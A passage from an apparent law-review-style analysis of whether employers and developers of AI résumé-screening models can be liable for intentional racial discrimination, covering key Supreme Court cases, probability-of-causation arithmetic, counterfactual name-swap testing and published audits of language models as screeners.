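The employer with the résumé model would find it harder to dispute the comparison group, because its records show exactly who applied and who advanced. In *Hazelwood*, the Court said reliable data of this kind would be "very relevant". The employer might still argue that the comparison should include only qualified applicants.

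The model advanced 2,000 of 5,000 white applicants and 1,500 of 5,000 Black applicants. If race had no connection with the results, the best estimate of the rate for both groups would be the pooled rate, 3,500 out of 10,000, or 35%. The standard error, which is the standard deviation of the gap between the two rates, is then

√(0.35 × 0.65 × (1/5,000 + 1/5,000)) ≈ 0.0095,

or 0.95 percentage points, so the 10-point gap is about 10.5 standard deviations. Chance alone would produce a gap that large less than once in a trillion trillion tries.

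The result depends heavily on the number of applicants, because standard deviations measure how confident one can be that a gap is real and are a poor guide to its size. If the employer had screened 100 people from each group and advanced 40 from one and 30 from the other, the selection rates would be unchanged, but the gap would be only about 1.5 standard deviations, and a court could not rule out chance. With 500,000 applicants in each group, a gap of half a percentage point would exceed five standard deviations. A popular screening product can therefore fail the test over a difference too small for most people to care about.

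The test also doesn't show why the gap exists. Suppose a professional certificate accounts for all of it. Among both Black and white applicants, the model advances 60% of those who have the certificate and 20% of those who don't. If half of the white applicants and a quarter of the Black applicants have it, the overall rates will be 40% and 30%. The gap is still 10.5 standard deviations, just as it would be if the model produced the same overall rates by marking down résumés with Black-sounding names.

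In *Castaneda*, Blackmun wrote that a large enough disparity, if unexplained, requires the conclusion that "racial or other class-related factors" affected the selection. The certificate might well be such a factor, since it is related to race. The inference of intent was reasonable in Hidalgo County because commissioners with wide discretion had made the choices and the state had offered no other explanation.

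### Pay and regression in Bazemore

Plaintiffs commonly use regression to test whether a factor like the certificate explains a gap. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Bazemore v. Friday* (1986), the employer was North Carolina's Agricultural Extension Service, which until August 1965 had a separate branch for Black staff and paid them less. Black employees sued, and the federal government joined them. The government's expert compared employees with the same job title, education and length of service, and found that Black employees earned on average $331 less than white employees in 1974 and $395 less in 1975. By 1981 the gap was smaller and no longer statistically significant.

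The Court of Appeals rejected the regressions because they left out some factors that affected pay, such as differences in raises between counties. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. Justice Brennan wrote that leaving out a variable normally makes a regression less persuasive but does not make it inadmissible. A Title VII plaintiff has to show that discrimination is more likely than not, rather than prove it with scientific certainty, and a regression that covers the major factors may be enough. Some regressions could still be too incomplete for a court to consider.

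The plaintiffs had plenty of other evidence. The Extension Service's own regressions for 1971 and 1974 produced similar results. Its expert at trial found a pay gap of $384 for 1975, which grew to $475 when he added a measure of job performance, though that analysis was missing a fifth of the data. The Service acknowledged in an internal memo that it paid Black staff less. The plaintiffs also identified 29 Black employees who earned less than white colleagues in the same county with comparable or lower positions and length of service. The Court thought this evidence made a strong case but left the decision to the Court of Appeals.

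Brennan criticized the Extension Service for listing factors that might affect pay without showing that they would remove the gap. In *Sobel v. Yeshiva Univ.* (1988), the Second Circuit made this a requirement, holding that a defendant who objects to a missing variable must show that including it would weaken the disparity. This helps plaintiffs, who rarely know everything an employer considered.

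Regression is harder to use on a model's decisions. If race is not an input and the model applies a fixed formula, applicants with identical inputs will get identical scores, so a regression that fully accounts for every input would find no effect of race, even if those inputs included names and ZIP codes. A regression that included only recognized qualifications, such as experience and certificates, might find a large effect. The two sides would then have to argue about which inputs are legitimate. *Bazemore* does not settle that, but it supports a plaintiff who includes the major job-related factors and leaves the employer to show that something legitimate is missing.

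### A person suing alone

The government brought *Teamsters* and *Hazelwood*, and a group of employees brought *Bazemore* with the government's support. In the Second Circuit's *Chin v. Port Authority of New York & New Jersey* (2012), eleven Asian American police officers sued their employer without forming a class, alleging that it had passed them over for promotion because of their race. The trial judge let the jury use the pattern-or-practice method, and the jury found for seven officers. The appeals court ruled that private plaintiffs could use that method only in a class action, but it found enough evidence that the Port Authority had discriminated against individual officers.

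The Second Circuit's main concern was the burden of proof. In an ordinary disparate-treatment case, the plaintiff always has the burden of persuading the jury that the employer intentionally discriminated against them, whereas the second stage of *Teamsters* shifts the burden to the employer. The Fourth Circuit had reached a similar conclusion in 1998. According to the law firm Venable (1998), the court reasoned that members of a class litigate common questions, while an individual litigates whether the employer discriminated in one specific instance. The court accepted that pattern evidence may be "useful and relevant" to an individual claim but held that it cannot prove the claim alone.

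Public Citizen (2012), a consumer advocacy group, acknowledged in a court brief that most judicial authority lets private plaintiffs use the pattern-or-practice method only in class proceedings. The group supported Parisi, a Goldman Sachs employee, and argued that forcing her out of a class would prevent her from effectively asserting her rights. The Second Circuit sent her claim to individual arbitration anyway. According to Mondaq's *Second Circuit Reverses Denial of Individual Arbitration in Title VII Class Action*, the court treated pattern-or-practice as a way of proving disparate treatment, not as a separate right to sue. An employer whose contracts require individual arbitration may therefore be able to keep its workers from using the method.

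There is a good argument that these courts drew the line in the wrong place. Stewart's first reason for the presumption was that a proven policy makes it more likely that any single rejection resulted from that policy, which is equally true whether one person sues or a thousand do. The strongest reply is that a lone plaintiff might turn a dispute about one job into a trial of everything the employer has done, but the plaintiff would still have to prove the policy before benefiting from the presumption. The limit is nonetheless the prevailing rule, so a rejected applicant who wants the presumption generally needs to join a class or persuade the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that enforces Title VII, to sue.

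### What statistics still do for an individual

Individuals usually prove disparate treatment by following the steps the U.S. Supreme Court set out in *McDonnell Douglas Corp. v. Green* (1973). Green, a Black mechanic, lost his job at an aircraft manufacturer in a general layoff in 1964. He protested that the company's decisions were racist and joined a demonstration in which drivers stalled their cars to block the roads to its plant. The company advertised for mechanics the next year but refused to rehire him, citing the protest.

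Powell, writing for a unanimous Court, held that Green first had to show that he belonged to a racial minority, that he was qualified and had applied for an open job, that the company had rejected him, and that it had kept looking for people with similar qualifications. These facts rule out the two most common innocent explanations, that the applicant was unqualified or that there was no vacancy. The employer then has to give a legitimate reason for the rejection, and the plaintiff can try to show that it is a pretext for discrimination.

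Powell wrote that, at the last step, statistics on the company's treatment of minority workers might help a court decide whether Green's rejection fit a general pattern. He warned that such statistics "may not be in and of themselves controlling" in an individual case, especially if the employer has a good reason for its decision. The most useful evidence would be that the company had kept or rehired white workers who did something equally serious.

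The applicant rejected by the résumé model could probably complete the first step if qualified for the job. The employer would reply that the score was below the cutoff, which is likely to be true, so pretext would be hard to prove. The 40% and 30% figures would give a court some reason to look more closely, but the applicant would still need evidence that the employer had used the score as an excuse. It would be strong evidence if recruiters regularly advanced white applicants with low scores but not Black applicants with the same scores, though that would be evidence about the recruiters' choices rather than the model.

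### A model nobody designed to discriminate

In *Teamsters*, Justice Stewart called proof of a discriminatory motive "critical" in a disparate-treatment case, though a court can sometimes infer motive from differences in treatment. If chance and the employer's lawful explanations cannot account for the gap, the most likely remaining explanation is that the decision-makers preferred one group. When a model produces the gap, the cause may instead be its formula, and a court cannot tell which it is from statistics like those in *Castaneda* and *Hazelwood*.

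The method of selection also differs. Subjective procedures strengthened the inference of intent in Hidalgo County because they let the commissioners discriminate without leaving evidence. A model that applies one fixed formula to every résumé gives much less opportunity for hidden discrimination. People still decide which product to buy, where to set the cutoff and when to overrule a score, and statistics about those decisions could support an ordinary pattern-or-practice case.

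Even so, a large enough gap might force an employer to explain it. The Court noted in *Castaneda* that a commissioner's mere denial that race played any part would not have been enough, and an employer that could say only that its software was neutral would be making a similar denial. An employer would probably defeat the inference of intent by showing how the model works and that nobody chose it because of race. Refusing to produce the model, or being unable to explain it, would be risky, since Texas lost partly because it offered no evidence of how the commissioners had selected grand jurors.

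An applicant would have a better argument if the model had learned from the employer's own deliberate discrimination. *Hazelwood* allows courts to treat past discrimination as evidence that it continued, particularly if the decision-making process has changed little. In *Bazemore*, the Court held that an employer could not keep paying Black workers less merely because the practice had begun before Title VII applied to it. A company that trains a model on years of its own racist hiring decisions is arguably continuing them. But the employer in *Bazemore*, the Extension Service, knew in 1971 that it was paying Black employees less, whereas an employer may not know what its model learned from old hiring records.

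## Can a developer be said to intend what its model does?

The developer may know no more than the employer about what the model learned. A plaintiff who alleges disparate treatment therefore has to look for a discriminatory purpose in the choices people made when they designed, tested and sold the product.

### An explicit rule

A developer's intent is easiest to show when someone wrote the protected trait into the software. iTutorGroup hired tutors in the United States to teach English online to students in China. According to the EEOC (2023), it programmed its application software to reject women aged 55 or older and men aged 60 or older, and turned away more than 200 qualified applicants because of their age. It agreed to pay $365,000 to settle the agency's lawsuit.

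HR Dive reports from the agency's complaint that one applicant gave her real date of birth and was rejected immediately. About a day later she submitted the same information with a more recent birth date, and the company offered her an interview. She had run a counterfactual test, which repeats the same case with only the protected trait changed. She could do this from outside because the rule depended on a single field and the software answered at once.

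A plaintiff who can prove such a rule does not need statistics or evidence of hostility, because whoever wrote the rule chose to reject people for their age. The case is a weak precedent, though. iTutorGroup denied the allegations, argued that its tutors were independent contractors whom the age discrimination law did not cover, and settled before a court ruled on either point. The law firm Seyfarth also notes that the complaint described only a check on dates of birth and never mentioned AI or machine learning, although many reports called it an AI case. A model that learns from data rarely contains a line of code like that check. But some employers now screen résumés with language models that follow written instructions, and an instruction to prefer applicants under 40 would be just as explicit.

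### A proxy chosen for its effect

A developer that wanted the same result less obviously could use the year an applicant finished school instead of a birth date. This would still be disparate treatment. In *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979), the U.S. Supreme Court wrote that a racial classification is presumptively invalid whatever its supposed motive, and that the same rule covers a neutral classification that is "an obvious pretext for racial discrimination". The Court cited *Gomillion v. Lightfoot* (1960), in which Alabama had redrawn Tuskegee's boundaries so that they excluded nearly all of the city's Black voters and none of its white ones.

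Proving that a proxy is a pretext is much harder when the developer has a plausible reason for using it. Suppose the résumé model deducts points for certain ZIP codes. The applicant has a disparate-treatment claim if the developer picked those ZIP codes to keep out Black applicants, but not if it picked them because employees with long commutes tend to quit sooner, even though the model would reject the same people either way. The applicant therefore needs evidence of why the developer picked those ZIP codes.

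How closely the proxy matches the group is part of that evidence. *Feeney* concerned a Massachusetts law that ranked every veteran who passed a civil service exam ahead of every nonveteran. Helen Feeney, a nonveteran, argued that the law discriminated against women. About 47% of the state's adult men were veterans, compared with 0.8% of its adult women. Justice Potter Stewart, writing for a majority of seven, concluded that the law was not a disguised preference for men, because it also disadvantaged too many men. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote in a concurring opinion that it disadvantaged 2,954,000 women and 1,867,000 men, so women made up about 61% of the people it hurt.

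The résumé model rejects 3,000 white and 3,500 Black applicants, so 54% of those it rejects are Black. An applicant who argued that the whole model was a disguised racial rule would have weaker figures than Feeney, who lost. A single input could match race much more closely than the model's overall results do, so the applicant would want to examine each input separately.

### A model that responds to names

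Often nobody has written a rule or picked a proxy. Suppose the developer trains the résumé model on past hiring decisions, and the model learns to deduct three points from résumés with names that are common among Black Americans. Real models have shown similar disparities. *Disparate (Algorithmic) Advantage* (Yunsieg Kim and Jacob Eisler, 2026) cites a study in which several language models scored about 361,000 résumés and produced consistent racial and gender disparities.

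Such a model makes it unusually easy to prove that race caused a rejection. The Supreme Court set the standard for proving causation under Section 1981, the 1866 law on equal rights in making contracts, in *Comcast v. National Association of African American-Owned Media* (2020). The cable company Comcast had refused to carry seven television networks owned by Byron Allen, a Black entrepreneur, citing low demand and limited bandwidth. Allen's company sued, and the Ninth Circuit let the case proceed on the theory that race need only have played "some role" in the refusal.

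The Supreme Court unanimously rejected that theory. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote that race must be a but-for cause of the plaintiff's loss, meaning that the loss would not have happened otherwise. A court should therefore ask "what would have happened if the plaintiff had been white?"

An expert can come close to rerunning a model's decision with only the applicant's race changed, which nobody can do with a human manager's decision. Suppose the cutoff is 70 and the applicant scored 68. The expert submits the same résumé under a name common among white Americans, and it scores 71. If the court accepts the name as a stand-in for race, race was a but-for cause of the rejection. If the applicant had scored 60 and the new name raised the score to 63, the model would have rejected the résumé under either name, and a Section 1981 claim over that rejection would fail.

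The applicant who scored 60 has two other arguments. Under Title VII, a plaintiff can establish a violation by showing that race was a motivating factor in the decision. If the result would have been the same without it, there is still a violation, but the law limits what the plaintiff can receive. Under Section 1981, the applicant could argue that the three-point deduction was itself the injury. Gorsuch left open whether Section 1981 protects the process of making a contract as well as the outcome. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg thought it protects both, because otherwise a lender could ask white borrowers for one reference letter and Black borrowers for five.

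Neither argument removes the need to prove purpose. Gorsuch treated the loss of a protected right and the cause of that loss as separate steps, and the Court had already limited Section 1981 to purposeful discrimination. When a person makes the decision, the same evidence tends to prove both cause and purpose, because a manager who would have hired the applicant but for race has reacted to race. The name test shows only how the software works, and the developer's staff may not have wanted the deduction or even known about it.

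### Releasing a model after a bad test

Suppose instead that the developer tests the model on sample résumés before release, sees the gap between 40% and 30%, and ships the product anyway. One could argue that a company intends a result it knows it will produce. Feeney made this argument about the Massachusetts legislature, which knew that most veterans were men. She relied on the common legal presumption that people intend the foreseeable consequences of their actions.

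Stewart agreed that the legislature had foreseen the effect, but he ruled against Feeney because discriminatory purpose "implies more than intent as volition or intent as awareness of consequences". She had to show that the legislature "selected or reaffirmed" the preference at least partly "because of" its harm to women, and not merely "in spite of" it. The evidence suggested that the state wanted to reward veterans. It had consistently offered the preference to women who served, and in 1943 had extended it to women in an unofficial auxiliary corps.

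*Feeney* interpreted the Constitution, but the same distinction would probably decide a disparate-treatment claim against a private developer. If a product manager at the developer writes, "The gap is bad, but customers are waiting," the manager is releasing the model in spite of the gap. If the message instead says, "Our customers will like what this does to their applicant pool," the manager may well be releasing it because of the gap. The test result is the same in both cases, so the applicant needs the message as well as the result.

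Knowing that a decision will harm a group is still some evidence of intent. In a footnote, Stewart wrote that when such harm is inevitable, a court can reasonably draw "a strong inference" that the decision-maker wanted it. But an inference is "a working tool, not a synonym for proof", and it failed in *Feeney* because helping veterans was a legitimate aim and the law's history was evidence against a hidden motive. A developer could rebut the inference in a similar way, for example by showing that its model predicted job performance better than any other version it had tried.

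That answer would be less convincing if the developer had an equally accurate model that passed 38% of white applicants and 35% of Black applicants. Such alternatives may be common. In *Race-Aware Algorithms* (2022), the law professor Pauline Kim explains that a prediction problem typically has no single best solution, and that models can perform equally well but make different predictions about individuals.

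Justice Thurgood Marshall would have given considerable weight to alternatives of this kind. His dissent in *Feeney* pointed out that only four states had a preference as broad as the one in Massachusetts, while others gave veterans extra points or used their status to break ties. He thought that because the effect was so lopsided and foreseeable, the state should have to prove that sex played no part in its choice. Justice Stewart, writing for the majority, disagreed. He wrote that discriminatory intent is either a factor in a decision or it is not, and that a milder preference would have been no more neutral. Under Stewart's approach, the developer's rejection of the fairer model would help the applicant but would probably not be enough to win.

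The word "reaffirmed" helps the applicant when the developer discovered an effect only after designing the model. The developer cannot have designed the model because of that effect, but each new release is a fresh decision made with knowledge of the test results. A developer that never tests its model avoids creating this evidence, which gives companies an incentive not to test. *Feeney* weakens that incentive, because finding a gap does not by itself make a company an intentional discriminator.

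### What the developer's records could show

People rarely write down that they want to discriminate, so courts infer purpose from other evidence. The U.S. Supreme Court listed the main kinds of evidence in *Arlington Heights v. Metropolitan Housing Development Corp.* (1977). A nonprofit corporation wanted to build low-cost housing in Arlington Heights, a suburb of Chicago, and the village refused to rezone the land. One plaintiff, a Black factory worker named Ransom, worked in the village but lived about 20 miles away and would probably have moved to the project.

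The Court held that the plaintiffs had to prove only that a discriminatory purpose was one motivating factor in the refusal, even if it was not the main one. The village would then have to show that it would have made the same decision anyway.

| Evidence of purpose | What the Court found in Arlington Heights | Where to look at a developer |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on different groups | Minority residents were 18% of the area's population and 40% of the income groups eligible for the housing | Selection rates and impact ratios from bias tests |
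| Historical background | The village had zoned the area for single-family homes since 1959 | Complaints about earlier versions; the source of the training data |
| Sequence of events | The village did not change its zoning when it learned of the project | Version history, such as a new input added just after more Black applicants began to pass |
| Departures from normal procedure | The village never asked its own planner for an opinion, but nobody proved that it usually did | A fairness review that managers skipped or overruled |
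| Departures from the usual criteria | The village had applied its policy on where apartments could go fairly consistently | A less accurate model released by a team that normally picks the most accurate one |
| Statements made at the time | The minutes dealt almost entirely with zoning | Design documents, staff messages, customers' requests, instructions to a language model |
| Testimony | A board member's testimony suggested no racial motive | Engineers, product managers and sales staff |

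The village won because the evidence gave the Court little reason to doubt its explanation. A developer could also win if its records showed a team trying to predict job performance and nothing suggested that anyone cared about the race of the people who passed. The most useful evidence for an applicant might be a departure from the usual criteria. If a team has always released its most accurate model and then picks a less accurate one with a wider racial gap, accuracy no longer explains the choice, and the developer has to give another reason.

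An applicant may have better access to witnesses than the plaintiffs in *Arlington Heights* did. The Court said that officials would testify about their motives only in extraordinary cases, and that privilege would often bar the testimony even then, partly because such questions intrude on other branches of government. That reason does not apply to a private company's engineers, although the company may claim that its bias tests are privileged.

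The applicant's larger problem is that *Comcast* requires a plaintiff to allege facts in the complaint that plausibly show but-for causation, usually before the plaintiff can demand the developer's records. A disparate-impact claim may be easier to start, and in 2024 the court in *Mobley v. Workday*, a lawsuit against a hiring software company, let such claims go forward.

### When nobody intended the model to use race

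The hardest case is the model that deducts three points for a Black-sounding name without anyone knowing. *Race-Aware Algorithms* describes an extreme version imagined by the law professor Charles Sullivan. A company hands all its hiring to a computer called Arti, with the single instruction "Pick good employees", and Arti chooses people by race or sex. Nobody at the company wanted this. Has the company still treated applicants differently because of race?

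There is a good textual argument that it has. The company applied a rule that failed a Black applicant and would have passed an identical white one. In *Comcast*, Gorsuch wrote that if a defendant would have responded differently but for the plaintiff's race, the plaintiff has not received the same right as a white person. He was discussing causation, but his words fit this applicant. *Feeney* also offers some support, because it held that motive does not matter once a rule classifies people by race. *Beyond Intent*, the student Note on risk scores, reads this holding as a second route to an equal protection claim, one that does not require proof of purpose.

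Pauline Kim came close to this position in *Data-Driven Discrimination at Work* (2017). Nachbar's *Algorithmic Fairness, Algorithmic Discrimination* (2021) cites her article for the view that existing law already prohibits systematic bias by computers, even if unintentional.

The opposing argument is that purpose is a state of mind, which software does not have. Pauline Kim herself wrote in 2022 that computers do not act with intentionality "in any sense relevant to antidiscrimination law", and that when she called an algorithm "race-aware" she meant the people who designed it. *Beyond Intent* agrees that algorithms lack intent, and looks for it in the designers' choices of training data, the outcome to predict and, in some cases, the inputs. But it warns that the designers of a complex system may not be responsible for exactly how it works, or able to explain it.

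Thomas Nachbar, a law professor, also thinks courts should ask about purpose, but he doubts that software makes purpose much harder to determine. He argues that nearly all discrimination law depends on purpose, and that courts have long had to infer the purpose of policies that institutions devise and other people apply. A clerk who enforces a company's hiring rule may not know why it exists, so a court considers the purpose of the people who adopted it. Similarly, a court can consider the purpose of the people who built and chose a model.

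In *Feeney*, the plaintiff also argued that the preference was biased by its nature, because the armed forces had long restricted the number of women who could enlist and Massachusetts had built that discrimination into its hiring. Stewart replied that this only restated the preference's effect and did not answer the question of intent. A developer that trained its model on other companies' biased hiring records could make the same reply.

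Suppose a professional certificate accounts for the whole racial gap in the résumé model's scores, as in the earlier example. The gap would not be disparate treatment under either view, because changing an applicant's race would not change the score. So even under the first view, not every racial gap is intentional discrimination.

This argument is harder to make when the model uses proxies for race. A model that deducts points for a ZIP code also deducts them from white residents, and one that deducts points for names more common among Black Americans also deducts them from white applicants with those names. A court would have to decide how closely a signal must match race before using the signal counts as using race. *Feeney* suggests that the match must be very close. Many names would probably come closer to that standard than most ZIP codes.

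The first view could also make it unlawful to correct a bias. Suppose the developer finds that supervisors have underrated Black employees, and it gives the model each applicant's race to correct for this. The scores now depend on race, so a strict version of the first view would treat the correction as discrimination against white applicants. Pauline Kim argues that some uses of race at the moment of prediction are not disparate treatment, though she acknowledges that the law is uncertain. The correction is hard to distinguish from the three-point deduction without asking why the developer did it, which makes purpose relevant again.

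The second view has a different drawback. If a recruiter deliberately took three points off every résumé with a Black-sounding name, an applicant rejected as a result would have a strong disparate-treatment claim. If software makes the same deduction and nobody knows, the rejected applicant is left with a disparate-impact claim.

For a model whose use of names nobody has noticed, the second view is closer to current law, since *Teamsters* treated motive as critical. The answer should change once the developer finds out, but the kind of test it ran matters. By comparing selection rates, a developer learns only that the model has an unequal effect, as the Massachusetts legislature knew its preference for veterans did, whereas from a name test it learns that the model treats people differently because of something very close to race.

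Stewart drew the distinction between "because of" and "in spite of" only after deciding that the veterans' preference was neutral between men and women. A developer that keeps selling its model after learning that it deducts points for Black-sounding names has a much weaker claim to neutrality. It could reply that names are not race and that it kept the model for its accuracy, and a court might accept that. But a company that kept using a recruiter's scores after discovering that the recruiter made the same deduction would find it very hard to persuade a court that it had no discriminatory purpose.

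## What does a group disparity show about one person's rejection?

Suppose the applicant can prove that the developer knew its model marked down Black-sounding names and kept selling it. The applicant still has to connect the deduction to their own rejection. The selection rates of 40% and 30% are only limited help with that, because many of the 3,500 Black applicants the model rejected would have failed under any name.

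### The arithmetic for one applicant

For now, this section assumes that the Black and white applicants were equally qualified. If the model had advanced Black applicants at the white rate of 40%, 2,000 of them would have passed instead of 1,500. The disparity therefore accounts for 500 of the 3,500 rejections of Black applicants. A court that knows nothing else about a rejected Black applicant can put the chance that they were one of those 500 at about 14%.

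This figure is the probability of causation, the chance that a particular person's bad result would not have happened without a given factor. The usual formula is (RR − 1)/RR, where RR, the relative risk, is one group's rate of the bad result divided by the other group's. The model rejected 70% of Black applicants and 60% of white applicants, so RR is 70 ÷ 60, or about 1.17, and the formula also gives 14%.

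The formula works only if the groups are comparable. If a professional certificate accounts for the whole gap, as in the earlier example, the probability that race caused any one rejection is zero. If instead the Black applicants were better qualified on average, 14% would be too low.

The formula also assumes that being Black never helped anyone. Suppose the model rejects 700 Black applicants whom it would have advanced under a white-sounding name, and advances 200 whom it would have rejected under one. The overall rates are still 40% and 30%, but 700 of the 3,500 rejected applicants, or 20%, lost their place because of their names. Group rates show only the difference between the number harmed and the number helped.

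Without the assumption that nobody benefited from being Black, 14% is therefore a minimum. *Individual Causation with Biased Data* (2023), a statistics paper, also gives a maximum, which here is the white selection rate divided by the Black rejection rate, or about 57% (40 ÷ 70). The share would be that high only if all 2,000 Black applicants who would have passed had they been white were rejected, and all 1,500 who did pass would have been rejected had they been white. That is hard to believe of any résumé model, but the group rates don't rule it out.

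### Why the minimum rarely exceeds 50%

A civil plaintiff normally has to show that a claim is more likely true than not, meaning a probability above 50%. Most employers reject most applicants, and when they do, group rates alone can never establish a probability that high.

The minimum equals 1 − (white rejection rate ÷ Black rejection rate). The Black rejection rate cannot exceed 100%, so the minimum cannot exceed 1 minus the white rejection rate, which is the white selection rate. If an employer advances 40% of white applicants, group rates cannot establish a minimum above 40% for a rejected Black applicant, even if the employer rejects every Black applicant.

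| Hypothetical decision-maker | White selection rate | Black selection rate | Impact ratio | RR of rejection | Probability of causation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The résumé model | 40% | 30% | 0.75 | 1.17 | 14% to 57% |
| A model that rejects every Black applicant | 40% | 0% | 0 | 1.67 | 40% |
| A very selective employer | 2% | 1% | 0.50 | 1.01 | 1% to 2% |
| A landlord who accepts most tenants | 95% | 85% | 0.89 | 3.00 | 67% to 100% |

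The impact ratio can indicate a large disparity when the probability of causation is low, and a small one when it is high. The selective employer halves a Black applicant's chance of advancing, yet almost everyone it rejects would have been rejected anyway. The landlord's impact ratio is above the 0.80 benchmark from federal employment regulations, but the landlord rejects Black tenants three times as often as white ones. If the two groups are comparable, at least two thirds of the rejected Black tenants would have been accepted if they were white.

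In the second row, the employer is almost certainly discriminating, but each rejected applicant has only a 40% chance of having lost a place because of race. A court would probably infer an intentional policy from such figures, and in a class action the *Teamsters* presumption would then require the employer to prove that it had a lawful reason for each rejection. An individual who sues alone does not get that presumption and still has to overcome the 60% chance that race did not cause the rejection.

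### Relative risk in toxic-injury cases

Courts face the same problem when people blame a drug or chemical for a disease. An expert can show that people exposed to it fall ill more often than others, but some of them would have fallen ill anyway. Judge Jack Weinstein wrote that an agency may restrict a toxic substance even if the probability that it causes harm is very low, but a tort plaintiff must establish a probability above 50% (quoted in Tortini's *Relative Risk of Two in Medical Malpractice Cases* (2014), a post on a defense lawyer's blog).

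Under the formula, that standard is met when RR exceeds 2, because (RR − 1)/RR then exceeds 50%. Tortini quotes the 1994 edition of the federal courts' *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence*, which gave a relative risk greater than 2.0 as the threshold for concluding that an agent probably caused an individual's disease. Some courts have treated this as a requirement. According to Tortini's *Courts and Commentators on the Use of Relative Risks*, a federal court in New York excluded an expert's opinion on causation in *Pozefsky v. Baxter Healthcare* (2001) and noted that sufficient epidemiological evidence requires a relative risk above two.

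If the groups are comparable, a relative risk above 2 is enough to show a probability of causation above 50%, but a lower one does not show that the probability is below 50%. *From Statistical Evidence to Evidence of Causality* (2013) warns against that inference because the probability calculated from relative risk is only a minimum when the exposure may have benefited some people. A plaintiff with a relative risk of 1.5 may still have a good case with other evidence, such as a test result linking the disease to the exposure.

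The rule of two is much harder to meet in hiring than in medicine. Many diseases are rare, so an exposure can multiply the risk several times over, but rejection is common. If an employer rejects 60% of white applicants, it could reject every Black applicant and the relative risk would be only 1.67. At most employers, even a total refusal to hire Black applicants would therefore fall below the threshold, so a court would be making a mistake if it borrowed the rule from toxic-injury cases.

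### McCleskey's figures and naked statistical evidence

This arithmetic favored McCleskey because most defendants did not receive a death sentence, even in the middle range of Georgia murder cases. In that range, the death-sentence rate was 2.4 times as high when the victim was white as when the victim was Black, so the probability of causation was at least 58%. In his dissent, which FindLaw reproduces, Justice Brennan made the same calculation for white-victim cases across the whole state. The death-sentence rate was 11% in those cases and 5% in comparably aggravated Black-victim cases, so 6 of every 11 defendants sentenced to death would not have been if their victims had been Black.

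These figures assume that the study had made the cases comparable. Powell was logically right that the risk of bias in any one case is smaller than the risk of bias somewhere in the system, but the smaller risk can still be more than half. Even a 58% probability fell short of the exceptionally clear proof of purpose the Court required.

Such figures would raise a broader concern even in an ordinary civil case. Evidence scholars call a probability that rests only on a person's membership in a group "naked statistical evidence." In a standard thought experiment, 1,000 people watch a rodeo, but only 499 of them have paid. The organizer picks one spectator at random and sues for the ticket price. The chance that this spectator did not pay is 50.1%, but few people think the organizer should win, because the organizer could then win against all 1,000 spectators on the same evidence, including the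 499 who paid.

Powell had a similar objection to the Baldus study. In the résumé example, all 3,500 rejected applicants have the same 14% probability that bias caused their rejection. But if the bias is the three-point deduction for Black-sounding names, the true probability is 100% for everyone who missed the cutoff by three points or less and 0% for the rest. The 14% applies to everyone only because the court doesn't know how far each applicant fell below the cutoff.

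Courts in toxic-injury cases accept group figures partly because nobody can observe whether a sick person would have stayed healthy without the drug. When a model makes the decision, better evidence may exist, so a court has more reason to ask for it. But the employer and the developer usually control that evidence, and it would be unfair to reject an applicant's claim for lacking a test that only the defendants could run.

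### Running the applicant's case again

McCleskey could not have the same jury hear the same evidence again with a Black victim, but an expert with access to a model can run a counterfactual test. For the rejected applicant, the steps would be as follows:

1. Recover the original conditions: the file as the software received it, the job description, the instructions given to the model, the model's version and settings, and the cutoff.
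2. Run the unchanged file many times. If the scores are not close to the one in the employer's records, the expert has not recreated the system that rejected the applicant.
3. Make copies that differ only in the name. Use many names common among white Americans, because a single name could score unusually well for reasons unrelated to race.
4. Make control copies with other names common among Black Americans. If these move the score as much as the white-sounding names do, the model may be sensitive to any change of name.
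5. Run all the copies as many times as the original. If the system ranks applicants against each other, keep the same competitors in the same order.
6. Compare how often each version passes the cutoff.

*Fragile preferences* tested language models on choices between two candidates and found that each model tended to favor either the first or the second position. When the candidates were a man and a woman, GPT-4o-mini picked the one in its favored position 92.8% of the time and the woman 54.8% of the time. A test that changed the candidates' order along with the name would mostly measure the effect of order.

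Repeated runs are necessary because many language models choose their words partly at random. Kim and Eisler point out that individual outputs may vary, but they come from a fixed distribution, so the pattern over many runs is stable enough to test. Suppose the original file passes in 10 of 200 runs, and the copies with white-sounding names pass in 190 of 200. The rejection rates are 95% and 5%, so RR is 19 and the probability of causation is at least about 95%. The applicant would have strong evidence that the name caused the rejection.

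The result may be less clear. If the original passes in 60 of 200 runs and the renamed copies pass in 120, the name halved the applicant's chance of passing, from 60% to 30%. The gap is about six standard deviations, so chance is not a plausible explanation. But the rejection rates are 70% and 40%, so the formula gives a minimum probability of only 43% that the name caused this rejection. The test shows that the model responds to the name, but not that the applicant would probably have passed under another name. The applicant could argue that the reduced chance was itself the injury, a question about Section 1981 that *Comcast* left open.

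The number of runs also matters. With 20 runs of each version, the same rates of 30% and 60% would be less than two standard deviations apart, and the employer could reasonably attribute the difference to chance.

A positive test shows what caused the rejection but does not by itself prove a discriminatory purpose.

### Audits of language models as résumé screeners

Researchers have run similar tests on a large scale, usually with fictitious résumés. One is the study of about 361,000 résumés that Kim and Eisler cite. An early version, *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models* (An, Huang and colleagues, 2024), covered only GPT-3.5. The researchers drew work experience, education and skills at random from realistic distributions, added a name that signaled race and sex, and asked the model to score each résumé from 0 to 100 for one of 20 entry-level jobs. Because they assigned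 the names at random, the groups were comparable by design.

Compared with white men, Black women scored 0.38 points higher, white women scored 0.22 points higher, and Black men scored 0.30 points lower. These small differences matter near a cutoff. With a cutoff of 80, which about 35% of the résumés met, Black men were 1.4 percentage points less likely to pass than similar white men, and Black women were 1.7 points more likely. VoxDev's *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025) summarizes the published study, which tested five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. All five favored women, and most scored Black men below white men.

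The probability of causation for any one rejected Black man would be tiny. If about 35% of white men passed, the model rejected about 65% of them and 66.4% of Black men, so the minimum probability is about 2%. The choice of categories may matter more to the rejected applicant, because an employer that compared all Black applicants with all white applicants could miss the penalty for Black men, which the advantage for Black women would offset.

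Later audits have often found differences in the other direction. Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities*, found that models slightly favored women and non-white candidates. They suspected the cause was the later stage of training, in which developers try to correct bias.

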